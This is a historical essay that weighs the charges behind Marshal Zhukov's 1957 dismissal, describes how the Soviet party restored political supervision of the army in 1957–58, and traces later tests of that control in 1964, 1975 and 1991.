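The accusation that looked most like preparation for a coup came from Suslov, who said that Zhukov had decided, without the Central Committee's knowledge, to set up a school for more than 2,000 saboteurs. Only three men were supposed to know about it: Zhukov, General Shtemenko of military intelligence, and General Khadzhi-Umar Mamsurov, who was to run it. Mamsurov had thought it his duty as a Communist to tell the Central Committee.

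Mamsurov's service record supports the outline of this story, since it shows that a new body of roughly the right kind existed under a man with relevant experience. According to generals.dk, a website that collects the careers of senior officers, he worked on a partisan staff and in military intelligence during the war. He gave up command of the 38th Army in July 1957 and headed a Centre for Special Assignments in the Main Intelligence Directorate from August to October.

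The same dates make it unlikely that Zhukov could have used the school to seize power in the autumn of 1957. If Mamsurov took charge in August, he had at most three months to gather and train anyone, so the figure of 2,000 was probably the school's planned size. The claim that only three men knew about the school is also hard to take literally, because a school of that size needs barracks, instructors and rations, and it belonged to a regular directorate of the General Staff. More likely, only three men knew its full purpose.

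That purpose may have been ordinary. Armies secretly train men to blow up bridges and headquarters behind enemy lines. But the need to hide such a school from foreign spies does not justify hiding it from the party leadership. The leaders remembered fearing Beria's troops in 1953, and men who can seize a headquarters abroad can also seize one in Moscow. Shtemenko, the head of military intelligence, made matters worse by reporting only to Zhukov, so the leaders could not have learned about the school from him either.

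Zhukov's general admission of ordinary official mistakes may have covered the school, but it is a weak reply. Kramer does not discuss the school when he argues that the charges were contrived, and this is a real gap in his case. Zubok may have had the school in mind when he named Shtemenko as the man Khrushchev suspected of plotting with Zhukov.

The actions and treatment of the supposed plotters count against a plot. Mamsurov, one of the three, went to the Central Committee of his own accord. Shtemenko lost his post, but CIA analysts found his name in a Soviet motoring magazine in September 1958, listed as a judge at a civilian motorcycle race in Kuibyshev. The leadership would hardly have left him free to do this if it had believed he had raised a secret force to overthrow it. Zhukov probably did conceal the school from the Central Committee, as he was accused of doing, but no evidence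 connects the school with any plan to use it within the Soviet Union.

### The other men with guns

The next accusations concerned the security services. One was that Zhukov wanted control of the border troops and the internal troops. Suslov also alleged, in detail, that Zhukov had recently proposed replacing the KGB chairman and the interior minister with military officers. He asked the plenum whether this was not an attempt to fill the posts with people personally beholden to Zhukov.

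Kramer calls this charge disingenuous, or at least highly misleading. He points out that Khrushchev offered no concrete evidence. Kramer also relies on the KGB's own history, which the Harvard Project on Cold War Studies' *Online Document Archive* describes as a top-secret, 639-page textbook completed in 1977 for training senior KGB officers. The project got its copy in Riga because the Russian one was still secret. The book does not mention any attempt by Zhukov to take over the security services. It records that the party leadership itself brought experienced party and military men into them after Beria's fall.

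If the leaders had been putting soldiers into the KGB since 1953, a proposal to put one at its head extended their own policy and did not prove the conspiracy Suslov inferred. His claim that Zhukov made the proposal is less affected. A textbook written twenty years later does not mention the proposal, but that omission is weak evidence that Zhukov never made it. He probably made at least part of it, since in June he had openly claimed the idea of dismissing Serov, the KGB's chairman, as his own.

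A defence minister could easily argue that border guards would be fighting in the first hour of a war and should be under the same command as the regiments behind them. Bregeda's list of charges gives no date or document for Zhukov's claim on the troops, so it is hard to say whether he made a formal proposal or only complained.

Still, the party leaders were right to refuse, whatever Zhukov's reasons. The KGB's job was to watch the army because it was independent of it. Under a general Zhukov had chosen, the KGB might have kept filing reports, but the Presidium would have had less reason to trust them. His accusers had a sound objection to the arrangement, but they undermined it by claiming to know his motive.

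### The film and the marshal's fame

Much of the plenum dealt with the charge that Zhukov had built a cult of himself. Suslov's main exhibit was a documentary film about Stalingrad, *The Great Battle*. Officials had ordered it in October 1953 to replace a 1943 film that gave Stalin too much credit. The film-makers finished it in early 1957 and then revised it several times. Zhukov told the Presidium on 26 October that he had not been involved with it. Suslov said this was untrue and that Zhukov had repeatedly intervened to enlarge his own part.

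Suslov relied on a letter from the minister of culture, Nikolai Mikhailov, who wrote it at Khrushchev's request on 25 October, after the decision to remove Zhukov had been taken. Mikhailov may have been telling the truth, but he knew what answer Khrushchev wanted, and it was a bad moment to defend Zhukov. Suslov also cited an article on the war for the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* and a majestic painting in the army museum.

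Zhukov was probably vain about the war, as he was about his part in June. Bregeda thinks some of the charges were exaggerated or far-fetched but still sees the beginnings of a new cult in the armed forces, with Zhukov in Stalin's place. Kramer argues that such self-promotion was normal in Soviet politics and that the glorification of Khrushchev in the late 1950s went much further. Both can be right, and vanity did not set Zhukov apart from most of the Presidium.

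The accusers were also competing with Zhukov for credit for the wartime victories. Khrushchev told the plenum that the chief hero of Stalingrad was Vasily Chuikov. He asked why Zhukov spoke only of his victories when he, like every other marshal, had also had failures. He added that Zhukov had a poor grasp of the latest technology, a remark the editors later softened. These criticisms had no bearing on Zhukov's loyalty, but they were useful because Central Committee members might otherwise have hesitated to condemn a national hero.

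A soldier who wants to rule needs people to know his name, so Zhukov's fame made him a more plausible dictator than Malinovsky, for example, would have been. But his fame came from the war, and he would have had most of it without a film or a painting.

### Adventurism and the American aircraft

In Soviet usage, a policy was "adventurist" if it left the country exposed. The CIA analysts concluded that the charge of adventurism against Zhukov meant nearly the opposite of wanting war. They suspected that he had been too willing to let foreigners inspect the country.

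The evidence here comes from two conversations. At an embassy reception in July 1957, Zhukov said he was prepared to open the whole Soviet Union to international inspection if that would help bring about genuine disarmament. One listener thought he would want the rest of the world opened in return. Zhukov also said that the Soviet forces were far smaller than the four million men the West supposed, and that he would like to publish the figure but Khrushchev and Bulganin did not agree. This was embarrassing, because in May Khrushchev had told American television viewers that he could not give the number without asking his defence minister, and that the government was always ready to answer the question. Six weeks after Zhukov's dismissal, the same listener asked Bulganin what "adventurism" meant. Bulganin talked at length about disarmament and ended by saying that some people in the Soviet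 Union favoured inspection and were guilty of adventurism.

The transcripts published forty years later support the analysts' view. In July 1955 President Eisenhower had proposed "Open Skies", under which American and Soviet aircraft would photograph each other's territory. Khrushchev told the October plenum that Zhukov had written to the Central Committee recommending that they accept, and that this "bordered on treason". He said the other members of the Presidium had protested heatedly. Marshal Sokolovsky, the chief of the General Staff, explained that Soviet maps were deliberately inaccurate and that the flights would have given the Americans the true coordinates of their targets, which they did not know. He added that Zhukov had talked the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, into supporting the idea. Khrushchev corrected him, saying that Gromyko had opposed it and Zhukov had signed alone.

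Khrushchev must have found this especially irritating, if a story he told Polish Communists in March 1956 is true. By his account, he called the proposal nonsense over cognac at Geneva, and Eisenhower suggested that the military might see it differently and that they should ask Zhukov. Khrushchev told Eisenhower he was welcome to ask, evidently expecting Zhukov to agree with him.

The facts behind this charge are fairly solid, but they do little to incriminate Zhukov. He submitted an unpopular proposal in writing to the Presidium, which was entitled to decide on it and turned it down. Two years later, he was indiscreet at a party. A man preparing to seize power would have had little reason to offer the Americans photographs of his bases, and even less reason to sign the offer alone. The analysts also considered whether he had opposed Khrushchev's risk-taking over Syria, which would fit his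 known worries about nuclear war, but they had no direct evidence. They thought the charge of adventurism mattered much less to his fall than the other two published charges.

### Planning, power and supervision

Khrushchev's speech conflated three claims that need different evidence: that Zhukov planned a coup, that he could have carried one out, and that he was making the army harder for the party to supervise.

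There is no good evidence that Zhukov planned to seize power. None of the historians who have used the plenum papers cites an order to a unit, a list of people to arrest or a conversation about taking power. The closest thing to such evidence is the school, which was new, unfinished and known to at least one man who reported it. Zhukov also spent three weeks of October abroad, when a plotter would have wanted to be near his troops. His mild punishment is weaker evidence against a plot than it looks, because the leaders had stopped shooting each other and had let Malenkov and Molotov live as well. But Malenkov and Molotov had tried to depose Khrushchev, and the party said so in public, whereas it kept the charge of dictatorship against Zhukov secret.

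It is harder to judge whether Zhukov could have carried out a coup. Even if Abramova is right about his importance in June, he only had to refuse to help the majority then. To seize power, he would have had to order Soviet officers to arrest the party's leaders, under KGB surveillance and with no committee to approve the result. Officers did not resist his removal, which supports the CIA analysts' doubts about his personal following, though he never tested it.

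The officers also had a formal reason to obey Khrushchev if his orders conflicted with Zhukov's. At the plenum several of them stressed that Khrushchev was chairman of the Defence Council, a body then unknown to the public, and so was in effect the commander-in-chief. On balance Zhukov probably could not have taken and held power in October 1957. He would have had a better chance with the KGB, the internal troops and a few thousand trained saboteurs under him, and Khrushchev could reasonably decide to prevent that.

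The claim about supervision has much better support. Zhukov reduced the political officers' influence and restricted what party meetings could discuss, and his accusers could produce the order. In the transcripts, Suslov said that Zhukov had proposed abolishing the Higher Military Council and that the Presidium had refused. Kramer explains that this council brought together the whole Presidium, including its candidate members, and all the commanders of districts, fleets and groups of forces. A district commander could therefore speak to the country's rulers there with the minister present. Suslov also said that Zhukov wanted to turn the districts' Military Councils, on which regional party secretaries sat, into advisory bodies under the commanders.

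If Suslov described this correctly, Zhukov was removing occasions on which party leaders could hear from his subordinates. He did ask permission to abolish the council, though, and accepted the answer. His Order No. 0090 of May 1956 restricted criticism, but it was an order about discipline. It cited insubordination, desertion, air accidents and drunkenness on a vast scale, including among officers. Sokolovsky, who signed the order with him, later spoke against him at the plenum. Zhukov had a real problem to solve, though some of his solutions also suited his dislike of being watched.

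The undisclosed school and Shtemenko's exclusive reporting fit this third claim better than the first. Both show that Zhukov considered his ministry's affairs his own business. That was a serious fault in a system where the party was supposed to know everything, and it was enough to justify his dismissal without an accusation of Bonapartism.

### The historians' verdicts

Deutscher gave the earliest full explanation, arguing that the real quarrel was about Stalin. In his account, which relied partly on reports from Moscow, Zhukov read out letters in June from Zinoviev, Bukharin and Kamenev, three Bolshevik leaders whom Stalin had executed, and so raised the question of clearing their names. In July, while Khrushchev was touring Czechoslovakia, Zhukov went to Leningrad and demanded trials for those responsible for the purges. Khrushchev had helped to run the purges in Moscow and Ukraine, so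 he was in danger himself. Deutscher saw the Leningrad visit as a bid for the leadership, and thought Khrushchev retaliated in the same way, by dismissing Zhukov while he was abroad.

Deutscher was probably right that talk of a reckoning alarmed Khrushchev. But his version of the Leningrad speech goes beyond the printed text, and he offered little evidence for his belief that the officer corps was split between Zhukov's reformers and a harder group around Marshal Vasilevsky.

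Bregeda reaches almost the opposite conclusion. He sees the removal as part of de-Stalinisation, because Zhukov had revived Stalin's style of command and his ban on criticism. He also says that Khrushchev was getting rid of a potential rival. The two writers focus on different sides of Zhukov, who wanted to expose Stalin's crimes, many of them against officers, but saw nothing wrong with Stalin's way of running an army.

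The CIA analysts attributed Zhukov's removal to his arrogance and his refusal to share command of the military with the party apparatus. They did not think Khrushchev saw him as a rival. *The Purge of Marshal Zhukov* sought the cause in how a totalitarian system works, which makes Zhukov's own intentions less important. Vladimir Naumov focused on the leaders' fear of public opinion. That fear explains why they hid the gravest charges, but not whether they believed those charges.

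Colton's 1979 account, which denied that party and army were natural enemies, has fared best. Kramer, who used the transcripts, judged that Colton's analysis held up very well. In October nobody spoke for the army against the party, and the marshals sided with Khrushchev, leaving Zhukov alone. Kramer also calls the affair "little more than a personal clash". This is probably too simple, because the disputes over the councils, the political officers and the KGB would have troubled any First Secretary facing a minister who held Zhukov's views and sat in the Presidium.

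Zhukov's memoirs do not settle the matter. In *An Autobiographical Pact*, Roberts (2014) shows how far Zhukov went to persuade readers that he was telling the truth, and how badly censorship before publication undermined that claim. Later editions restored many of the cuts. Even a complete text would be the account of a man with a grievance, and Khrushchev's memoirs have a similar problem because he dismissed Zhukov.

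Kramer and Zubok disagree less than they seem to. Zubok claims only that the atmosphere of the time gave Khrushchev reasons for suspicion, which could exist without a plot. Kramer's claim that the plenum produced no evidence of a plot is well supported. His claim that Khrushchev clearly did not fear one is less so, since the notes of the Presidium's private discussions were still closed when he wrote, and he says himself that they held key information about Khrushchev's motives. Khrushchev may genuinely have feared something that Zhukov never meant to do. He had just learned of a secret school from one of the three people who supposedly knew about it, and he could not know what else the ministry had not told him.

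## How the Main Political Directorate's authority was restored

The October plenum's resolution dealt at length with Zhukov's faults and only briefly with how to restore the supervision he had weakened. In the passages Kletskov quotes, the Central Committee told commanders, political officers and party organisations to improve political work, strengthen discipline and rally the troops around the party and the government. The practical measures came in the secret letter of 19 October, personnel changes that winter, and a set of regulations during 1958.

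The CIA analysts of 1959 knew those regulations only from extracts in the press. Kletskov, a political officer who worked under the regulations, quotes several of their main provisions. He is reliable on the rules but less so on their effects, because he wanted to show that the plenum had done the army good. To protect military secrets, he gives only percentages, nearly all of which improve. In one unit, the share of men rated outstanding in their training rises from 10 per cent in 1957 to 95 per cent in 1961, and among Communists from 12 per cent to 100. Units were by then publicly pledging to reach such targets, so their officers had a strong incentive to rate generously.

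### A new title and a seat on the councils

The Main Political Directorate's old title had placed it under the Ministry of Defence. Between 4 and 24 October 1957, while Zhukov was abroad, it was renamed the Main Political Directorate of the Soviet Army and Navy. Some observers concluded that the party had removed it from the minister's control entirely, and that Zhukov fell because he refused to accept this. The CIA analysts disagreed. They inferred that the Directorate had kept its old status, half in the ministry and half in the Central Committee, because official lists of dignitaries placed its next head above generals of higher rank. The new title was probably meant to show officers that their political deputies did not work for the minister. The CIA's *Political Control of the Soviet Armed Forces* (1980) still uses it.

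The party also strengthened the political chiefs' position on the army's councils. The letter of 19 October reportedly ordered that the Directorate's head join the ministry's Supreme Military Council, probably the same body as the Higher Military Council that Zhukov had wanted to abolish. The evidence that he did join is indirect. The CIA analysts inferred it from a similar change in the military districts, where the party merged the posts of political member of the Military Council and head of the district's political directorate. The first general they found with the combined title was N. M. Aleksandrov of the Kiev district, on 30 October 1957.

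The merger made the district's political chief more powerful. He now sat on the council beside the commander and also ran every political officer in the district, so he could raise his subordinates' reports with the council. But the merger may also have deprived the party of a separate reporting line. In the armies of 1951, according to the CIA's informant, a general on the council reported separately from the political officers. If the districts had a similar arrangement, the leaders could compare two accounts of the same troops before the merger, but afterward received both from one man.

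The change also forced out at least half of the top political officers in the districts and groups of forces, because one post replaced two. Some of them may have been Zhukov's supporters, but the CIA analysts thought that reorganisation explained most of the departures. Zhukov had complained in 1956 that the political bodies had too many posts, and his opponents reduced the number at this level.

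According to Kletskov, the Central Committee made two further changes. It created a bureau inside the Directorate to decide important questions collectively, which made the Directorate less dependent on one man's judgment. It also gave political bodies and party organisations a larger part in selecting, posting and appraising officers. The second change probably mattered more to an ordinary major than any new title, because his next promotion could depend on it.

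### Zheltov, Golikov and Malinovsky

Aleksei Zheltov had won his quarrel with Zhukov, but he kept his post for only about two months after the plenum. Around the new year the leadership moved him to a job of about equal importance as head of the Central Committee's administrative department, which approved appointments and checked the work of the security services, the border guards and the prosecutors. His replacement, Colonel General Filipp Golikov, was a career soldier. He had held a front-line command in the war, had done staff and diplomatic work, and was running the academy of the armoured forces.

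The CIA analysts could only guess why the leaders removed Zheltov. He was apparently unpopular with lower-level commanders, and he had let the dispute with Zhukov become a public scandal just before the revolution's fortieth anniversary. The leaders may also have wanted to reassure officers that no general purge was coming by conceding that the political apparatus shared the blame. Kletskov's account supports this last explanation, reporting that speakers at many party meetings after the plenum criticised the Directorate. The leaders were about to tell commanders that they had neglected political work, which would have been awkward while Zheltov, who had been in charge of that work, kept his post.

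Golikov was better placed to deliver the message. Commanders could dismiss Zheltov's advice on training because he had no field experience, but it was harder to dismiss a general who had commanded troops. In October Suslov had treated Zhukov's wish to put officers in charge of the KGB and the Interior Ministry as a sign of dangerous ambition. In January the party itself put an officer in charge of its own supervisors, though this time the party leaders chose him rather than the minister.

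The new minister, Marshal Rodion Malinovsky, was a member of the Central Committee but did not receive Zhukov's seat in the Presidium. No document explains why. Personal distrust is unlikely, because the CIA analysts described him as a strong supporter of Khrushchev. More probably, the leaders had learned from Zhukov's promotion, which had made him an equal of the men who would decide his disputes with the Directorate.

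The leaders kept Zhukov's successor, Malinovsky, out of the Presidium (as the Politburo was then called), and so avoided having to write a clearer rule on whether the Directorate answered first to the minister or to the Central Committee. The exclusion continued after Malinovsky's tenure. Harriet Fast Scott noted in Air & Space Forces Magazine that no defence minister reached the Politburo again until 1973.

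### More lectures and freer meetings

In mid-November 1957 the Directorate announced that officers' classroom hours in political theory would "more than double" in 1958. It said the officers themselves had suggested this, which is hard to believe because they had been agreeing with Zhukov in private. The new minimum was 50 hours a year. Officers probably minded the timing more than the number of hours. Kletskov writes that before 1957 they had studied theory irregularly and in the evenings. The 50 hours came out of duty time, which Zhukov had wanted to keep for military training.

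General Mironov, the Directorate's head of propaganda, announced in *Red Star* on 10 January 1958 that soldiers' classes would again concentrate on political subjects and that attendance was compulsory. By 1962 soldiers had three or four hours of classes a week and two half-hour sessions on current events. The party had thus roughly restored the load of 1951, when the CIA's informant reported four hours of lectures.

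Kletskov says that Zhukov had abolished the sessions on current events, but cites no order and gives no date. *Red Star* was still demanding the sessions in September 1955, so if Zhukov did abolish them, he must have done it later.

Party members also began to criticise their commanders again. At meetings in the Tallinn garrison after the plenum, they complained about a ship's captain, Rumyantsev, who had cancelled party and Komsomol meetings on his own authority, and a battalion commander, Gerasimov. When Gerasimov walked into a Komsomol meeting and nobody reported to him as military courtesy required, he made the young men stand up and sit down repeatedly. These cases were easy because both officers had interfered in party or Komsomol business. It was harder to decide how far a meeting could go into training, discipline and readiness, which now appeared regularly on its agenda.

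In January and February 1958 party conferences in every district and fleet discussed how to put the plenum's decisions into effect. They recommended that the political officer point out shortcomings to the commander and that the two correct them together. Party members would suggest remedies at a meeting that the commander attended, and he would accept fair criticism. The leadership was also careful to criticize both commanders and political officers. On 18 February the navy's newspaper, *Soviet Fleet*, attacked captains who neglected their sailors' political education, as well as "dry-land political workers" who had never boarded a ship.

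### The reprimand over gunnery

Many party organisations in companies and battalions largely ignored this procedure. According to the CIA study, they began requiring commanders to report on their work and criticised them on the principle that all party members were equal. Some members were taking revenge for the harsh discipline of Zhukov's time, and others were acting against the commander on behalf of political officers. Another CIA paper says political officers in these years exerted their influence "sometimes to a degree irritating" to commanders.

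*Red Star* described one such case on 24 May 1958. After a company held gunnery practice, a party bureau (the small committee that runs a party organisation between meetings) called in the company commander to report on the results. It then decided to reprimand him "with an annotation on his record".

The party bureau was entitled to discuss the shooting, since the Instructions of April 1957 exempted only a commander's orders from criticism. But it also summoned the company commander to account for himself, as his military superior would, and punished him for the result. The battalion commander was already responsible for judging the company's gunnery and could impose his own penalties. The company commander therefore answered to two authorities for the same shooting, and some of the party members judging him might be men he commanded. An officer in that position has good reason to set his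 men easier targets or to consult the bureau before planning the next exercise.

In March, a regimental party secretary, a major, had already objected to bureaus demanding general reports from commanders, arguing that this infringed on the orders that the Instructions protected. His objection was reasonable because a commander can hardly explain poor results in a firing exercise without explaining what he ordered his men to do, which leads the bureau to judge his orders.

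Other party organisations took over running their units. Kletskov mentions a meeting which resolved that Communists should march around the camp only at parade step and in correct uniform. Another meeting, concerned about the men's food, told its bureau to look into buying sheep for the unit's farm, although supply was the commander's job. Kletskov thought such interference dangerous, because a commander whose job is taken over by the party organisation loses confidence, becomes wary and stops making demands on his men. Zhukov had defended his ban on criticism in January 1956 with much the same argument.

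The leadership started to restrain the party organisations in May. *Red Star* criticised them on 18 May, though its report of the gunnery reprimand six days later suggests that the practice had not stopped. In articles published over the summer, the political chiefs of the districts warned party organisations, and so indirectly the political officers who directed them, against usurping the commander's functions. They also criticised commanders who rejected fair criticism or pulled rank on party secretaries.

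### The regulations of 1958

The Central Committee then wrote the compromise into rules. It revised the Instructions to party organisations and issued regulations for the Komsomol, the Military Councils, the army's party schools and the political bodies. The regulations on the political bodies, approved on 30 October 1958, described them as the party's leading organs for party-political work in the armed forces, which meant that political sections drew their authority directly from the party. They were also made responsible for the party's influence on "the whole life and activity" of the forces, a phrase broad enough to cover almost anything a commander did.

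The Military Councils regained the right to consider all important questions in their districts and fleets, and they answered to the Central Committee and the government for the troops' readiness. Kletskov adds that senior party officials of the republic or region now had to attend council meetings, where they had equal rights. If the new rules worked as written, a regional party secretary could question a district commander's decisions at these meetings without going through the ministry.

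The revised Instructions dealt with the problem behind the gunnery case. Kletskov says that previously a party meeting could not call to account an officer who had subordinates. If that rule was still in force in May 1958, the bureau had no right to punish the company commander. Point 18 gave primary party organisations the right to deal with offences against party rules by their members, including most officers. It exempted the commanders of regiments, ships and separate units and their political deputies. A party commission attached to the next higher political body would hear their cases, but only if the head of that body referred them.

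A colonel commanding a regiment was thus safe from punishment by his own lieutenants and sergeants, but not by the political chief above him. A company commander had no such protection. His party organisation was supposed to punish him for breaches of party duty and let his superiors judge his gunnery, but the line was not very clear, because a party bureau could call poor preparation for the range a failure of party responsibility. On the whole, the new rule shifted power over senior commanders from the party meeting to the professional political apparatus, and so to the Directorate.

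The Central Committee also strengthened the party organisations. It set up party committees in regiments, on ships, in district headquarters and in the ministry, and gave battalion organisations the rights of primary party organisations. The share of companies with their own party group rose from 40 per cent in the 1950s to 93 per cent in 1961.

### What survived of Zhukov's programme

Zhukov might have accepted a surprising amount of the settlement. The table compares it with his policy as minister.

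| Question | Under Zhukov | By the end of 1958 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of political work | Discipline, the commander's authority, better training | The same |
| Officers' political theory | Evenings, irregularly | At least 50 hours a year in duty time |
| Soldiers' political classes | More military subjects | Mainly political subjects |
| Criticism of commanders at party meetings | Forbidden if it touched their service duties | Allowed, but not of their orders |
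| Party punishment of a regiment's commander | Not by his unit's party meeting | By a commission under the higher political body |
| District Military Councils | Weakened | Full rights, answering to the Central Committee |
| Political officers' military training | Compulsory | Compulsory, with exchanges of posts |

On paper, the party restored the Military Councils completely. It also regained control over the Directorate's leadership, which Zhukov had threatened by trying to remove Zheltov, and ended the defence minister's membership of the Presidium. Criticism of commanders at meetings survived too, and in 1966 RAND still described commanders as open to criticism from subordinates of every rank.

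The political officer did not regain the commissar's power to block an order. The CIA analysts found no formal change in his relationship with the commander, and by the autumn of 1958 the official line was again that political work should strengthen one-man command. The party also kept the Directorate's double subordination, although it could have confined the Directorate to the ministry, or abolished the army's political bodies and relied on party organisations alone, as it had done in the transport ministries and the ordinary police after the 1956 congress. The analysts thought Golikov's replacement of Zheltov fitted a pattern, since the leaders had moved people around before when they could not settle a difficult policy question.

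The paperwork Zhukov had complained about also persisted. Kletskov claimed that political workers spent more time on ships and with the troops after the plenum, but he admitted in 1962 that units were still receiving a very large amount of paper. He also described inspectors' old habit of finding a problem in a unit, keeping quiet about it, and then raising it at the next conference to show how well informed they were. A political section that worked this way might know about a problem for weeks before anyone corrected it.

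The most ambitious part of the settlement extended one of Zhukov's ideas. He had wanted political officers to learn enough about weapons and tactics to be useful to commanders. Golikov wanted officers who could do both jobs, and in *Pravda* on 29 August 1958 he called for systematically assigning commanders to political work and political officers to command. Malinovsky supported him in *Red Star* on 1 November. The hope was that commanders and political officers would stop quarrelling if each had done the other's work.

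By mid-1959 the CIA analysts knew of no senior commander except Golikov who had become a political officer, and no district political chief who had taken a command. They expected this mixing of the two careers to begin at lower ranks, and Kletskov shows that it did. By 1962 the Soviet Union had no separate schools for political officers. They trained as commanders, engineers or other specialists, and the party chose them because they had shown a talent for party work.

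Commanders were moving into party posts as well. In one naval political section, officers in command posts held 17 per cent of the seats on party bureaus in 1956 and 50 per cent in 1961, while the share held by engineers and technicians rose from 24 to 40 per cent. Kletskov welcomed this, because bureaus had often consisted of whoever was least busy. Among the section's new candidate members, however, the share of sailors, soldiers and non-commissioned officers rose from 36 per cent in 1956 to 83 per cent in 1961, partly because most officers had already joined. There were more ordinary servicemen to speak at meetings, but officers increasingly controlled the bureaus that ran the party organisations between meetings.

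The CIA analysts had expected exchanges of posts to make political officers more like soldiers much faster than they made soldiers political, because commanders greatly outnumbered political officers. They thought the party might eventually become alarmed at losing control and stop the exchanges. If it did not, and the hostility between the two groups disappeared, the party might no longer need political officers. A political officer who had trained as a gunner could tell whether a company commander's excuse for bad shooting was genuine, but he was also more likely to sympathise with the commander and leave the matter out of his report.

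## Later tests of party control over armies

After 1957 no Soviet commander turned his troops on the party leadership on his own initiative. The restored supervision may have helped prevent this, but no such revolt ever tested it. Even in October 1957, when supervision was weaker, no regiment moved to save Zhukov. In the crises that did come, the party's leaders turned on Khrushchev in 1964, and the defence minister and the head of the KGB acted together against Gorbachev in 1991.

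### October 1964

The men who removed Khrushchev owed him much of their advancement. Leonid Brezhnev, the chief plotter, had met Zhukov outside the Presidium's door in June 1957 and asked him whose side he was on. According to *The Soviet Union under Brezhnev*, Brezhnev had done his own military service as a political instructor in a tank unit.

On 12 October 1964, while Khrushchev was on holiday at Pitsunda on the Black Sea, the other leaders met in Moscow and agreed to call him back on the pretext of discussing agriculture. Mlechin, in *Октябрьский (1964 г.) пленум и судьба страны*, a popular history without source references, describes Brezhnev telephoning Khrushchev with blue lips and a trembling voice. The plotters had learned from 1957, when Khrushchev had Central Committee members flown to Moscow and his own people briefed them as they landed. This time the plotters summoned the members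 without telling him.

The plotters against Khrushchev in 1964 depended heavily on the KGB's chairman, Vladimir Semichastny. According to Mlechin, Semichastny ordered military counter-intelligence, above all in the Moscow district, to tell him at once of even minor troop movements. These KGB officers, once the First Secretary's independent source of news about the army, were now watching for any unit that might come to his aid. Semichastny met Khrushchev at the airport on 13 October, replaced his bodyguards and cut his telephone links, so Khrushchev could not ring his wife, who was at a Czechoslovak spa. He gave in the next morning, and that evening the Central Committee accepted his departure without debate, in the same Kremlin hall where his rescuers had gathered in 1957.

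CIA analysts had little direct evidence of the KGB's role in the plot against Khrushchev and inferred its complicity from the plot's success. The CIA's *The Soviet Political Scene* (1964), written eleven weeks later, suggested that for most of the time the KGB had helped by doing nothing that might disturb the appearance of business as usual. Khrushchev was warned through his family. In *My Father Nikita Khrushchev's Downfall*, Sergei Khrushchev recalls that a former KGB guard told him of the plot weeks beforehand and that his father at first dismissed the story as nonsense. The guard could hardly have gone to the KGB, because its chairman was one of the plotters.

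The army did even less. The CIA's analysts guessed that the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, and several other marshals "did precisely as they were told--nothing". One Soviet source told the agency that the plotters had sounded out Malinovsky and that he had promised the army would not rally to Khrushchev. The marshals owed Khrushchev their posts, but they had also watched him cut budgets and shrink the ground forces.

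This inaction may still have been decisive. The CIA analyst Irwin Halpern, in *The Military and the Succession Problem in the USSR*, thought that Khrushchev would probably have survived if the military had sided with him. According to Halpern, the plotters did not need to win over the whole high command. Disagreements among the marshals mattered little because only the defence minister had operational control of the troops, and "whoever owns him virtually owns the army". Khrushchev had treated the army as his personal domain and kept his colleagues from forming close ties with it. This protected him against a rival with friends among the generals, but left him exposed if Malinovsky, the defence minister, changed sides.

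The CIA's *Information of Possible Interest for Dissemination from Project AERODYNAMIC* (1965) reports a rumour that Malinovsky joined the plot only after the plotters told him Semichastny was already with them, and that they used the same tactic on Semichastny. The story came from a Soviet Ukrainian by way of an American traveller, so it is weak evidence. It still shows how two organisations that were supposed to check each other could stop doing so. A defence minister plotting alone must fear that the KGB will report him, and a KGB chairman must fear the army's tanks, but these fears largely disappear if each believes the other has joined.

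The Main Political Directorate, now under Aleksei Yepishev, seems to have played no part in Khrushchev's removal. Its political officers monitored soldiers, who were not involved in the plot. In November the Central Committee promoted Yepishev and Semichastny to full membership, though the CIA analysts thought this fairly routine. Malinovsky received no promotion and was soon rumoured to be in trouble. He had reportedly suggested to the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, that the army had played a key role in removing Khrushchev. The new leaders probably disliked this claim, since Zhukov had boasted in much the same way after June 1957.

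In both 1957 and 1964, the winning side had the support of the KGB's chairman and did not have the defence minister against it. This pattern fits both years better than theidea that the system protected the party's collective leadership, since a majority of the Presidium lost in 1957. Torigian (2022) supports this reading in *'You Don't Know Khrushchev Well'*, arguing from newly available archives that Khrushchev could have taken countermeasures in 1964, that timing mattered and that the plotters themselves thought removing him was highly risky. If Khrushchev had listened to his son and dismissed Semichastny, the KGB's chairman, that September, the same supervision might have protected him.

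### Grechko's seat in the Politburo

Khrushchev's fall left it unclear who could order Soviet forces into action. He had made himself supreme commander, and CIA analysts expected the soldiers to press his successors for a precise answer and to offer to take on the authority themselves, an offer the politicians were unlikely to accept. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Brezhnev's later biographies describe him as chairman of the Defence Council from 1964, so the First Secretary apparently kept the main link to the army.

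In April 1973 Marshal Andrei Grechko, Malinovsky's successor, became the first defence minister since Zhukov to enter the Politburo. The leaders evidently no longer thought it too dangerous for a defence minister to sit there. Unlike Zhukov, who had won his place by helping to decide a leadership fight, Grechko was an old wartime associate of Brezhnev's joining a settled leadership. The foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, and Yuri Andropov, chairman of the KGB, which watched the army, joined the Politburo with him.

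The arrangement ended in 1976, when Grechko died and Dmitri Ustinov, who had made his career in the arms industry, succeeded him. The ministers after Ustinov were again career soldiers, but they were only candidate members of the Politburo and their position was weak. In May 1987 a West German teenager, Mathias Rust, flew a light aircraft past the air defences and landed by Red Square. Within days the Politburo dismissed both the minister, Sergei Sokolov, and the commander of the air defence forces. The party leader could now remove a defence minister in a single meeting, without the careful preparation that Zhukov's dismissal had required.

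A political officer led the best-known mutiny of these years. In November 1975 Valery Sablin, the deputy commander for political affairs of the frigate *Storozhevoy*, locked up his captain at Riga and took the ship to sea, hoping to broadcast a call for a new communist revolution. Aircraft bombed the ship until it stopped, and Sablin was later tried and shot. His post had helped him, because his job was to gather the crew and talk politics to them. The mutiny involved one ship and failed within hours, so it is weak evidence about political officers in general. But the party had chosen Sablin to keep the crew loyal, and it had no second political officer on board to watch him.

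### August 1991

In August 1991 the defence minister, Marshal Dmitri Yazov, and the KGB's chairman, Vladimir Kryuchkov, were among the plotters who tried to depose Mikhail Gorbachev, the country's president and the party's general secretary. Kryuchkov was apparently the ringleader of the eight-man State Committee that declared an emergency on 19 August. Yazov joined mainly to stop a treaty, due to be signed the next day, that would have loosened the union and, in his view, broken it up. One of his deputies, General Valentin Varennikov, was among the men who detained Gorbachev at his holiday villa in the Crimea. *The Russian Military's Role in Politics* (Brusstar and Jones, 1995) gives the fullest account of what the army did.

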